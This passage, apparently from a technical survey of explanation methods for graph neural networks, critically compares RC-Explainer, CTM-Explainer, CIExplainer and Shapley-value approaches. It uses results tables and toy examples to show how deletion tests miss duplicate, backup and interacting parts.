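An edge that earned a large reward becomes more probable in similar situations later. The printed formula multiplies each choice by the reward from that step alone. Many reinforcement-learning methods also credit an action with the rewards that follow it, which would help with pairs such as X and Y. RC-Explainer's training doesn't, so the policy network learns to reproduce step-by-step screening, including its tendency to miss such pairs. The appendix lists a beam search, which keeps several partial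 subgraphs instead of one and may recover some of the missed pairs.

A trained RC-Explainer is fast because it doesn't have to run the explained network for every candidate edge in a new graph. But this means the explanation reflects what the policy network predicts from other graphs, rather than measured effects of the new graph's edges. As with Gem, a user can check the explanation by running the explained network on the chosen subgraph.

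### Results on three datasets

Wang and colleagues tested RC-Explainer on three kinds of graph, each with a different network to explain.

| Dataset | Graphs | Classes | Average number of edges | Accuracy of the explained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 4,337 | 2 | 31 | 80.6% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K (online discussions) | 4,999 | 5 | 595 | 64.4% |
| Visual Genome (scenes in photographs) | 4,443 | 5 | 18 | 64.0% |

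They trained the explainers that need training on 80% of the graphs, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the rest, averaging the results of five runs. Of the six rival methods, SA and Grad-CAM use gradients. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn masks that keep some edges and suppress others. CXPlain learns to predict what happens when a feature is hidden, and PGM-Explainer randomly alters nodes and fits a probabilistic model to the results.

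The main measure, ACC@10%, is the proportion of test graphs for which the network predicts the same class from the top 10% of edges as from the full graph. The top 10% is four bonds in an average molecule and two relations in an average scene. ACC-AUC summarises the same accuracy over shares of edges from 10% to 100%.

| Explainer | Molecules, 10% | Molecules, all sizes | Discussions, 10% | Discussions, all sizes | Scenes, 10% | Scenes, all sizes |
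|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 0.568 | 0.767 | 0.158 | 0.362 | 0.695 | 0.829 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.608 | 0.764 | 0.158 | 0.399 | 0.894 | **0.917** |
| GNNExplainer | 0.607 | 0.872 | 0.125 | 0.429 | 0.735 | 0.802 |
| PGExplainer | 0.674 | 0.899 | 0.175 | 0.412 | 0.580 | 0.757 |
| CXPlain | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.279 | 0.439 | 0.578 | 0.775 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.603 | 0.737 | 0.300 | 0.377 | 0.535 | 0.754 |
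| RC-Explainer | **0.986** | **0.964** | **0.472** | **0.521** | **0.976** | 0.901 |

RC-Explainer has the best score in five of the six columns, and its lead is largest for small explanations. On the discussions, it beats the best rival by 57% in relative terms, but its subgraphs still fail to reproduce the network's prediction more than half the time. (The text of the paper puts this gain at 25.51%. It also gives RC-Explainer's ACC-AUC on the discussions as 0.901 and calls that close to optimal, but 0.901 is the figure for the scenes.)

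Grad-CAM does better than RC-Explainer on the scenes when explanations of all sizes are counted. Wang and colleagues suggest that the objects in a scene may be more informative than the relations between them. The image of a road might be enough for the network to predict "street", and Grad-CAM's gradients account for such node features. RC-Explainer scores only edges, but each edge brings its two endpoints into the subgraph, so the effect of "car on road" includes the effects of the car and the road. RC-Explainer's accuracy on the scenes also drops steeply when the explanation grows from 10% to 20% of the edges. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop partly to subgraphs unlike the training data.

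They conclude that causal explainers, in which they include CXPlain and PGM-Explainer, generally do better than "statistical" ones. The table supports this only for RC-Explainer. PGM-Explainer has the lowest score on the scenes by both measures and the lowest ACC-AUC on the molecules, and CXPlain does worse than all four statistical methods at 10% on the scenes.

The paper's examples are more persuasive for molecules than for scenes. In one mutagenic compound with two nitro groups, RC-Explainer found both, while the other methods found at most one. It first chose a nitrogen–oxygen bond from each group, then completed the groups. This order makes sense if the aim is to raise the prediction quickly, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that the bonds within one group form a special coalition.

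For a street scene, RC-Explainer chose "car on road" and "van in street", while other methods often chose relations involving trees or people. Wang and colleagues call these relations spurious because trees and people merely tend to appear in street scenes. But a network may have learned to rely on something that accompanies the class, as in Behnam and Wang's example of the house-shaped pattern. If it relies on trees, a tree is a cause of its prediction.

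### Contrast, sanity checks and speed

The class-specific score was meant to tie an explanation to one class, so the most direct test is whether the explanation changes for a different class. Wang and colleagues rank the edges for the predicted class and again for another class, then compute the rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the lists are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues ignore its sign and treat values near 0 as best.

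RC-Explainer scored 0.311 on the molecules (second of the seven methods), 0.481 on the discussions (fourth) and 0.306 on the scenes (first). These results are respectable but not decisive for a method designed around the target class.

The measure is questionable when there are only two classes. In the invented molecule, inserting A changes the probability of "mutagenic" by +0.55 and that of "not mutagenic" by −0.55, and every other part also has equal and opposite effects on the two probabilities. A correct ranking of single parts for one class is therefore the exact reverse of the ranking for the other. The correlation between the two rankings is −1, but the measure ignores the sign, so the score is 1, the worst possible. SA's score of 0.975 on the molecules could mean that its two rankings were nearly identical, which would be a fault, or that they were nearly opposite, which would not.

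In the sanity check, Wang and colleagues replaced the trained network with an untrained one that had random parameters. If the explanations hardly change, they can't depend much on what the network learned. The correlation between RC-Explainer's rankings for the two networks (lower is better) was 0.248 on the molecules, 0.465 on the discussions and 0.309 on the scenes, which placed it third, fourth and second. By these figures it did worst on the discussions, though Wang and colleagues single out the scenes as its weakest case and say that it passed safely. GNNExplainer did much better on the discussions, with 0.040, despite its poor accuracy. An explainer can evidently be sensitive to the network without finding subgraphs that reproduce the network's predictions.

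The running times for one new graph, in seconds, were as follows.

| Explainer | Molecules | Discussions | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| PGExplainer | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| GNNExplainer | 2.57 | 2.14 | 2.71 |
| CXPlain | 1.74 | 13.4 | 1.77 |
| PGM-Explainer | 1.19 | 64.2 | 1.58 |
| RC-Explainer | 0.680 | 23.8 | 0.339 |

RC-Explainer is faster than GNNExplainer on small graphs but about eleven times slower on the discussions, where it has to consider hundreds of edges at each step. The table leaves out the comparison I would most like to see, which is with exhaustive screening, the method RC-Explainer is meant to replace.

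Lin and colleagues' figures for Gem give a rough estimate of how long screening would take. Gem's distillation took 0.09 seconds and about 60 runs of the network per molecule on the same dataset. At that speed, screening would find the top four bonds in about 0.2 seconds and rank all 31 in about 0.7, roughly the time RC-Explainer takes. The hardware and networks differed, so the estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, but it suggests that someone with a single molecule could measure the effects directly. A learned policy makes more sense for large graphs such as the discussions, where its explanations were least accurate.

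### A test close to the training reward

The accuracy results are weaker evidence for RC-Explainer than they seem, because ACC@10% measures almost exactly what Wang and colleagues trained it to do. The training reward includes +1 whenever the network predicts the target class from the subgraph alone, and ACC@10% counts how often this happens. The rest of the reward favors a higher probability for the same class. None of the other methods trained on this reward. CXPlain, for instance, learns from hiding features, which is closer to deletion.

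The test graphs were new to the explainer, so the result isn't circular. It shows that RC-Explainer learned to find small subgraphs from which the network makes the same prediction as from the full graph, and that it does this better than methods designed for other purposes. The network may not have relied on those edges when it processed the full graph, though, and this result can't settle whether it did.

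Nitro group A in the invented molecule passes the accuracy test perfectly, but it would fail a test of whether removing the explanation changes the prediction, since B is enough to keep the label. In the terms of *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, the first test measures sufficiency and the second measures necessity, and an explainer trained for one can easily do badly on the other.

The accuracy test is also easy to pass for some graphs. If a network predicts "not mutagenic" from nearly any fragment without a nitro group, almost any such fragment passes as an explanation of that label. For non-mutagenic molecules, RC-Explainer tended to choose carbon–hydrogen bonds, and Wang and colleagues explain that the network wouldn't call a subgraph of such bonds mutagenic. That is true, but it hardly explains why the network classified a particular molecule as non-mutagenic.

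Accuracy doesn't penalise unnecessary edges either, as long as the predicted label stays the same, so the extra nodes that RC-Explainer returned in Behnam and Wang's tests wouldn't lower it.

A deletion test would be a useful complement, but it would have its own problems. In an exploratory check, *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* scored fixed GNNExplainer rankings both by deleting edges and by silencing their messages. The scores differed in seven of 11 combinations of dataset and network, and repeated runs of GNNExplainer often gave different results. The paper also cites Azzolin and colleagues (2026), who construct explanations that score well without explaining the model. A high score on any single measure is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model, especially when the explainer was trained on something close to that measure.

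### CTM-Explainer

Several later methods use the individual causal effect as a reward or a score. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) apply it to temporal graphs, which record interactions, such as e-mails or edits to a web page, and their times. In their example, a network predicts that a person will join a high-risk organisation. The person has recently shared a generic post, made a specific inquiry and written an off-topic reply, but only the inquiry is responsible for the prediction.

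Their method, CTM-Explainer, looks for a set of events whose removal does the most to weaken the prediction. (It can also add invented events, but the experiments use only removals.) It is therefore a deletion counterpart of RC-Explainer. If G′ is the graph after the changes made so far, the effect of also removing event e is

effect of e = p(target | G′) − p(target | G′ without e)

This difference already names the target class, so it has no need of a repair. Xu and colleagues nevertheless replace it with a score that covers every class:

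score of e = sum over classes y of p(y | G′) × log [p(y | G′) / p(y | G′ without e)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two predictions are. It is never negative, whichever way the prediction moves, so it brings back the problem Wang and colleagues set out to fix. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.70. Removing one event lowers it to 0.50, for a score of 0.08, while removing another raises it to 0.90, for a score of 0.15. The second event gets nearly twice the reward, even though removing it makes the network more confident in the prediction the explainer is meant to weaken.

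This divergence differs from the increase in the prediction's entropy, although Xu and colleagues present the two as equivalent. In the second case, the entropy falls by 0.29 while the divergence is positive. The divergence also needs the same repeated runs of the network as the original difference, since it compares the same two predictions, yet Xu and colleagues argue that the original difference requires a lot of computation because of those runs.

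They tested CTM-Explainer on two temporal networks, TGN and TGAT, using records from Wikipedia, Reddit and Enron, as well as two synthetic datasets. For each of 800 test cases, the explainer chose from 20 candidate events close to the target in the graph and in time. The table gives the change in the network's output after removing the explanation, for the explanation size that worked best. More negative values are better. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.) The untrained version keeps its random initial parameters.

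| Network and dataset | Best rival | CTM-Explainer, untrained | CTM-Explainer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGN, Wikipedia | −2.83 | −3.05 | −3.07 |
| TGN, Reddit | −3.47 | −5.07 | −5.09 |
| TGN, Enron | −2.24 | −2.82 | −2.69 or −2.83 |
| TGN, synthetic 1 | −14.97 | −10.59 | −11.49 |
| TGN, synthetic 2 | −26.07 | −24.07 | −24.64 |
| TGAT, Wikipedia | −5.39 | −5.67 | −5.71 |
| TGAT, Reddit | −6.94 | −8.39 | −8.42 |
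| TGAT, Enron | −1.48 | −1.45 | −1.51 |
| TGAT, synthetic 1 | −10.14 | −9.75 | −10.14 |
| TGAT, synthetic 2 | −7.20 | −6.37 | −8.47 |

The trained version clearly beats the best rival in seven rows, ties in one and loses in two. The paper's tables are inconsistent for Enron. On a second measure, which combines results across sizes, the trained version loses to a rival in three of the ten cases, although the paper's text reports it as best in all ten.

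The results for the untrained version are more damaging. On the real data, the untrained version does almost as well as the trained one and beats every rival in five of the six rows. An explainer with random parameters has learned nothing about causal effects, so the reward can't be responsible for most of CTM-Explainer's advantage there. The untrained version probably does well partly because the measure takes the best result over all sizes, up to 95% of the candidates. When an explainer removes 19 of 20 events, the choice of which one to leave hardly matters. Training helps on the synthetic data, most of all with TGAT on the second dataset.

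The gain in speed is more convincing. CTM-Explainer took 104 to 536 seconds for the 800 test cases, while T-GNNExplainer, which searches through many combinations of events, took about 10,500 to 37,500 seconds. CTM-Explainer was 42 to 152 times faster, depending on the case.

### CIExplainer

Other researchers score subgraphs by their causal effect without training an agent to build them. Jiang and colleagues' survey describes this as adopting the causal effect directly as the criterion for an explanation. *Causal Inference Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Kumar and Soares, 2024) proposed an explainer based on causal inference and applied it to medical referrals. Kumar and Soares also co-wrote *CIExplainer++* (Caldas, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CIExplainer. This method perturbs the graph and searches for the subgraph with the highest causal effect on the prediction,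 using the potential outcomes of the medical trial. A companion method, G2TeXplainer, turns the subgraph into a written explanation.

The published scores for CIExplainer are intersection over union, a different measure from RC-Explainer's accuracy. It is the size of the overlap between the explanation and a known correct answer, divided by the size of the two sets combined. A perfect match scores 100, and two sets of four bonds that share only one bond score 14.

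| Dataset | Intersection over union |
|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 92.94 |
| Tree-Grid | 93.25 |
| BA-2Motif | 75.03 |
| MUTAG | 17.51 |

The first three datasets are synthetic graphs with planted patterns, which CIExplainer mostly recovers. It takes an average of 0.553 seconds per node on these datasets. On MUTAG, the only real dataset in the table, its overlap with the expected answer is small.

The low score could mean that CIExplainer picked the wrong bonds, or that the network doesn't use the bonds in the answer key. The key presumably reflects what chemists know about mutagenicity rather than what this network learned. If a molecule has two nitro groups and one of them is enough for the prediction, an explainer that returns only one will miss half of the key while correctly identifying a sufficient cause. Running the network on CIExplainer's subgraph, on the bonds in the key, and on the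 molecule with each of those two sets of bonds removed would help tell these cases apart.

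## What an unchanged prediction can mean

Some of the runs that would clarify CIExplainer's score on MUTAG could easily leave the prediction unchanged. If the network still predicts "mutagenic" without the bonds in the answer key, it may still have used those bonds when they were present. *Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) presents an explainer, TRACER, that assumes a feature was not used if replacing it doesn't change the output. TRACER replaces features of an input with a baseline value, compares the outputs, and leaves out of the explanation any feature whose replacement has no effect.

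The inference needs three things to be true:

- The intervention removed the information that the part carried.
- The measure of the output would have registered any difference the part made.
- A part that the network uses makes a difference while all the other parts stay in place.

Replacing a cat's black fur with black pixels violates the first condition, because the picture stays the same. The other two conditions can fail even with a perfect reference input. In most of the examples below, an input is 1 if a part is present and 0 if it is absent, so setting the input to 0 clearly removes the part.

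### A part that never matters

The inference is correct for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₂ makes no difference whatever the value of x₁. But a single deletion tests only one setting of the other parts. In the invented molecule, adding C raises the probability of "mutagenic" by at most 0.02, whichever nitro groups are present, while A has a large effect whenever B is absent. So the network hardly uses C but does use A, even though deleting either one leaves the label unchanged.

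This comparison required testing each part under four settings of the other parts. For one bond in a molecule with twenty bonds, the other bonds have 2¹⁹, or 524,288, settings. Even if the bond made no difference to the prediction in any of them, the same kind of bond might still affect the network's prediction for another molecule.

### Labels and saturated outputs

The predicted label is the coarsest measure of the output. Deleting A lowers the probability by 0.10 but doesn't change the label. A deletion that lowers a probability from 0.51 to 0.49 does change the label, even though its effect is only 0.02. Whether the label changes therefore depends heavily on how close the input was to the decision boundary.

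Diallo and colleagues score explanations by perturbing the features that an explainer marks as important and recording the share of test images whose label changes. This is reasonable for comparing explainers on the same images, but a low score could mean that the network was very confident rather than that the explanation was wrong.

Probabilities have a similar problem near 0 and 1. A two-class network typically computes a logit, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

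probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Suppose two parts each add 5 to a logit that would otherwise be 0. With both present, the logit is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. Deleting one part lowers the logit by 5 but the probability by only 0.007. Deleting the other as well lowers the logit by another 5 and the probability by 0.49. The parts contribute equally to the logit and don't interact in it, but they look like duplicates when judged by the probability. This is because the output is saturated, meaning it is on a flat stretch of the curve where even a large change in the logit has little effect.

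Measuring effects on the logit avoids this problem. In the invented molecule, inserting A into the empty graph raises the logit by 2.58, and deleting A from the full graph lowers it by 1.36. The deletion effect is about half the insertion effect in logits, but less than a fifth of it in probabilities. So part of the gap in probabilities comes from the conversion, and the rest comes from overlap between A and B.

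Using the logit doesn't help if the saturation occurs earlier, in a hidden neuron. Gradients can also vanish where the function is flat, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) shows this with ten images of a handwritten zero, five with the highest probability for the correct digit and five with the lowest. For the correctly classified images, the gradients were close to zero, as if no pixel mattered. Integrated gradients avoided this problem because the gradients were large partway between the baseline and the image.

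### Duplicates and backups

Three small functions show how the effect of one part can be zero without saturation or rounding. OR outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, AND outputs 1 only if both are, and the majority function outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are. In each case, all inputs are present and the reference value is 0.

| Function | Effect of deleting one input | Effect of inserting one input | Joint effect of all inputs |
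|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OR is a pure case of redundancy because either input is enough, so deleting one changes nothing while the other remains. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered without Suzy's rock, or without Billy's, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither rock broke it.

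Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that when two separate sets of causes are each sufficient for an outcome, no member of either set is a "but-for" cause, one without which the outcome would not have happened. A deletion effect tests for but-for causes, so it does not identify either rock as a cause.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports a similar example from Faber and colleagues that uses graphs. A graph belongs to a class if it contains pattern A or pattern B. If it contains both, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Faber and colleagues conclude that researchers should test explainers on synthetic graphs with known answers instead of by deleting parts of the input. That helps only if the network has learned to use both patterns, since a network that learned only A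 would also correctly classify a graph that contains both.

Part of a pattern can be enough for the same prediction as the whole. Many tests of graph explainers use a house-shaped pattern as the correct explanation. Himmelhuber (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that the whole house, its triangular roof alone, and its square base alone each led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. An explainer that returns only the square may therefore have found everything needed for the prediction. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduces a generator of synthetic graphs meant to rule out such redundant explanations.

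A backup is slightly different from a duplicate. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. If a is Suzy's throw and b is Billy's, the outcome is

y = a + b(1 − a)

When a is 1, the second term is 0 and Billy's rock does nothing. When a is 0, Billy's rock breaks the bottle if he throws it. This formula gives the same output as OR for every combination of a and b, so both throws again have a deletion effect of 0 and an insertion effect of 1. But this time only Suzy's rock broke the bottle. No experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in the steps between input and output.

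Mueller gives examples of this pattern, called preemption, from language models, where some components take over when researchers disable others. Mueller writes that disabling the active component would reveal it, while the backup would stay hidden until the active one was gone. But disabling the active component reveals it only if the backup is weaker, because a perfect backup would leave the prediction unchanged.

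Exact duplicates may be uncommon. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. Mueller also acknowledged that when several components produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. For example, deleting one of the invented nitro groups has an effect of 0.10 rather than 0. But researchers often discard every component whose effect falls below some threshold, so they treat a small effect the same as none.

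### Parts that work only together

In an AND function, neither input affects the output unless the other is present, so causal screening can miss pairs of edges that work only together.

Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, found both problems in data on 6,497 wines. They predicted each wine's quality from chemical measurements and compared how much each measurement helps alone with how much it adds to all the others. Leaving out one measurement at a time underrated density, chlorides and volatile acidity, because other measurements carried some of the same information. Testing each one alone missed the role of residual sugar, which helps in combination with density. They fitted a new model for each set of measurements, so the results describe the information in the data rather than how one fixed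 network works. For a fixed network, an insertion effect larger than the deletion effect suggests that a part is redundant with others, while a larger deletion effect suggests that it works in combination with them.

Mueller recommends intervening in both directions and keeping a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or if injecting it produces the behaviour. This rule finds both inputs of OR and of AND, but it misses all three inputs of the majority function, even though together they determine the output. Each input looks unused because removing one when all three are on still leaves a majority, and turning one on when all three are off is not enough to make one.

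Testing pairs is enough for three inputs, but other functions may require testing larger groups. If a function needs any five of nine inputs, then deleting four from the full set has no effect, and neither does inserting four into an empty input. Only changing five or more inputs has an effect, and there are 126 groups of five. Methods that credit parts for their effects in many groups can handle such cases, but they need more runs of the network.

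### Influences that cancel

A part can also contain two influences that cancel. Suppose a network judges whether a film review is positive, and one sentence says that the acting is superb but the plot is dull. If the first half adds 2 to the logit and the second half subtracts 2, deleting the whole sentence leaves the prediction unchanged. Deleting only one half changes it, so whether we find an effect depends on how we divide the text into parts.

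Some explainers omit opposing evidence even when the parts are separate. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) discusses a known weakness of GNNExplainer, which cannot distinguish evidence against the target class from irrelevant material and drops both. With two classes, running it again with the other class as the target recovers the evidence against the first.

Influences can also cancel inside the network. In another of Hall's examples, which Mueller retells, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the boulder makes no difference to whether the hiker survives. With x for the boulder, h for ducking and y for survival, the example becomes a tiny network:

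h = x
y = 1 − x(1 − h)

The output is 1 whether x is 0 or 1, so x has no effect on it. But x changes h, and forcing h to 0 while x is 1 would change the output to 0. Zhao, Luo and colleagues make the general point in *On Consistency in Graph Neural Network Interpretation* that two inputs with the same output may have been processed differently.

Whether this network "uses" x depends on the question. Because x never affects the output, we can ignore it if we want to know what determines the prediction, but not if we want to understand the computation. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. Marks and colleagues had kept only the components that affected the model's output, and found one that promotes the next item in a sequence but apparently receives no input from earlier components. Measuring effects on that component instead, Mueller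 found earlier components that respond to particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

### Screening out a duplicate

Causal screening treats duplicates in a way that is easy to misread. Suppose we change the invented molecule so that A and B are exact duplicates. The probability of "mutagenic" is 0.30 for the empty graph and 0.85 with A, B or both, and adding C to any of those three raises it to 0.86. If screening chooses A first, the scores for the next step are:

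B: 0.86 × log(0.85 / 0.85) = 0
C: 0.86 × log(0.86 / 0.85) ≈ 0.01

A two-part explanation therefore consists of A and C. It includes C, a carbon bond that hardly matters, and leaves out B, a nitro group that could have produced the prediction on its own. If the program had broken the first tie the other way, the explanation would have been B and C.

Wang and colleagues write that a score near zero means the edge is either redundant given the edges already chosen or unable to explain the target prediction. The finished explanation omits both kinds of edge without distinguishing them. This is fine for a user who wants a short, sufficient reason for the prediction, but a chemist who removed A to change the prediction would find that it stayed the same.

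The explanation, A and C, also passes one of the two usual tests and fails the other, just as A alone did with the original probabilities. The label stays the same in both tests, with a probability of 0.86 when the network runs on A and C alone and 0.85 when it runs on B after A and C are deleted. The explanation passes the first test because A and C are sufficient for the prediction, and fails the second because they are not necessary.

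Running the network on an explanatory subgraph alone is the same as deleting everything else. If the prediction survives, concluding that the rest of the graph (here, B) didn't matter repeats the original mistake. Diallo and colleagues likewise require an explanation to reproduce the original output on its own. A meets this requirement, but if TRACER tested the nitro groups one at a time, its rule about interventions without an effect would exclude both.

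### Three inputs to a recurrent network

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' test of a trained recurrent network is a good example of the problem. Each sequence began with three informative numbers, all close to 1 for one class or close to −1 for the other. The three were therefore near-duplicates, and any one of them would usually be enough to identify the class. The network classified 98.94% of the sequences correctly.

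The researchers replaced the three input numbers, one at a time, with noise around 0. Out of a million predictions, replacing the first number changed 1,956, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. They concluded that the network doesn't use the third number.

The joint effect must be far larger than these counts suggest. If all three numbers were noise, nothing would distinguish the two classes, and any network's accuracy would fall to about 50%. For that to happen, at least 489,000 predictions in a million would have to change, compared with 1,965 for the three separate replacements combined.

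The result for the second number shows why zero changes is weak evidence. Suppose the network ignores the third number. When the first is replaced, only the second is left to indicate the class. Replacing the first changed just 0.2% of the predictions, so the second number alone must be enough for nearly all of them. Yet replacing the second changed only nine predictions. If a number that important can have an effect so close to zero, a count of zero for the third number can't show that the network ignores it.

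The average causal effect of zero for the third number is better evidence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' shortcut evaluates the network near the average input, where the first two numbers are about 0 and can't substitute for the third. However, their plots showed only positive contributions, so a negative effect would also have appeared as zero. The average test error is harder to interpret. Replacing the third number left it at 0.01059, while replacing the second raised it to 0.01072. If this error were the share of wrong labels in the same million sequences, the rise would mean 130 more wrong labels, but only nine labels changed.

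A more direct test would replace the first two numbers together and keep the third. If accuracy stayed well above 50%, that would show the network can use the third number as a backup. If accuracy fell to 50%, that would show the network can't use the third number by itself, and the researchers' conclusion would be much more convincing.

### Several kinds of zero importance

Raskutti and colleagues argue that "unimportant" has several meanings and that researchers should say which one they are testing. They call each meaning a form of null importance, by analogy with the null hypothesis in statistics.

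| Kind of null importance | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Global functional | The function never depends on the feature, whatever the other features are |
| Local functional | The function doesn't depend on the feature for any input close to this one |
| Pointwise functional | The gradient for the feature is zero at this input |
| Marginal statistical | The feature alone carries no information about the outcome |
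| Conditional statistical | The feature adds no information to that in the other features |
| Risk-based | The best model of a chosen type predicts equally well without the feature |
| Causal | Setting the feature to different values doesn't change the distribution of the outcome |

A deletion effect of zero means only that the function has the same value at the original input and the altered one, which is a weaker condition than global functional nullity. For f(x) = x(1 − x), the output is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so replacing 1 with 0 has no effect, although the gradient at 1 is −1 and most other replacements would change the output. An input can also be locally null and still have a nonzero deletion effect. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 is flat around x = 1, but replacing 1 with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

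The statistical kinds of nullity concern the data rather than the network. Suppose two features are always equal, and three networks compute the functions below. The first two functions are examples from Raskutti and colleagues. The effects are for x₁, with both features equal to 1 and a reference value of 0.

| Function | Deletion effect of x₁ | Insertion effect of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
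| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the larger of x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 |

All three networks make identical predictions on every real case. In all three, x₁ is conditionally null, because it adds no information once x₂ is known. But only the first network ignores x₁. The deletion effect is the same for the first network as for the third, which uses x₁ as a duplicate of x₂. The second network shows that a feature can be redundant in the data and still have a clear effect on a fixed network.

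Raskutti and colleagues ran a similar comparison on simulated data with three pairs of near-copies and twelve irrelevant features, where the outcome depended on the average of each pair. One method fitted a new model without each feature in turn. It gave the near-copies so little importance that they didn't stand out from the irrelevant features, because a new model could rely on whichever copy remained. Integrated gradients, applied to the true function, gave both copies high scores. (One of the paper's tables lists the second copy in each pair as causally null. This seems to be a mistake, since the simulation computes the outcome from both copies.)

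Averaging can also make an input's effect appear to be zero when it isn't. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the individual curves were steep but their mean was nearly flat. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so changing either input always changes the output. The direction of the change depends on the other input, so if the other input is 0 and 1 equally often, the average effect is zero. Raskutti and colleagues point out that Shapley values and integrated gradients can hide a feature's influence in the same way.

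These distinctions matter when a bank wants to show that its network treats men and women equally. If the network doesn't use the field for an applicant's sex, changing that field has no effect on any prediction, and sex is globally functionally null. Demographic parity, a common standard of fairness, requires predictions to be statistically independent of sex, which is a form of marginal nullity. The network could fail this standard by relying on occupation, if occupation is correlated with sex, even though every individual causal effect of the field for sex is zero.

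## Crediting parts that duplicate or depend on each other

In the invented molecule, deleting nitro group A lowers the prediction by 0.10, while inserting A into an empty graph raises it by 0.55. Both numbers are correct, but each gives A's effect for only one choice of which other parts are present. Several measures combine a part's effects across many such choices, but they differ in how they credit duplicates and parts that work only together.

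### Averaging over orders

Shapley values, which average what a part adds over all possible orders, come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Janzing and colleagues write the average as a sum over sets of parts:

φᵢ = Σ [g(T with i) − g(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

The sum runs over every set T that leaves out part i, and g(T) is the output with the parts in T minus the output on the reference. There are n parts, |T| is the size of T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size among the other parts. Each weight is the share of all orders of the parts in which exactly the parts in T come before i. The parts of the invented molecule can be ordered in six ways.

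| Order of adding the parts | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A, C, B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| B, C, A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| C, A, B | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| C, B, A | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.013 |

The averages sum to 0.66, the difference between the network's predictions for the full molecule and the empty graph. A and B get equal credit, whereas causal screening gave most of the credit to whichever came first.

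But averaging hides how the parts interact. Suppose two inputs are both on and are added one at a time. In an OR function, the first input adds 1 and the second adds nothing, while in an AND function only the second adds 1. Every input has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both functions, so the values don't show whether deleting one input would leave the prediction unchanged, as in OR, or reduce it to 0, as in AND.

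Duplicating a feature can also raise or lower the total credit for the information it carries, depending on the function. If height and a second feature are the inputs of an OR, each gets 1/2, and recording height twice, in inches and in centimetres, raises its total to 2/3. If they are the inputs of an AND, recording height twice lowers its total from 1/2 to 1/3, because a copy of height now usually comes before the second feature, which then completes the pair and gets the credit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes as an axiom that recording the same fact twice shouldn't distort an explanation. It reports that SHAP is known to inflate the credit of duplicated features, which happens in the OR example but not in the AND example.

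### Sampling the orders

Exact Shapley values need the network's output on all 2ⁿ subsets of the n parts. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates them by adding the parts in randomly sampled orders. It explains forecasts from time series and treats every measurement at every time step as a separate part, so weather data with 14 measurements an hour for 24 hours have 336 parts. It uses each random order both forwards and in reverse, so that each part comes before every other part in one of the two orders. With 32 such pairs of orders, explaining one forecast takes 64 × 337 = 21,568 runs of the network, compared with 337 for deleting each part once. The sampling error with 32 pairs was at most about 5% for eight of the nine networks tested, but 36% for the ninth, which forecast exchange rates.

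TempShap scores each part by how much it reduces the forecast's squared error, so, like Gem, it needs the true outcome. In the researchers' test of redundancy, two equally noisy copies of one signal determined the outcome, and six other features were noise. They measured how much worse the forecast became when they deleted both copies, and what share of this joint value each method credited to the pair. For leave-one-out, the pair's credit is the sum of the effects of deleting each copy alone. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the share that leave-one-out would credit to the pair if an accurate network simply added the two copies.

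| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, additive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% | 51% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% | 56% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% | 83% |

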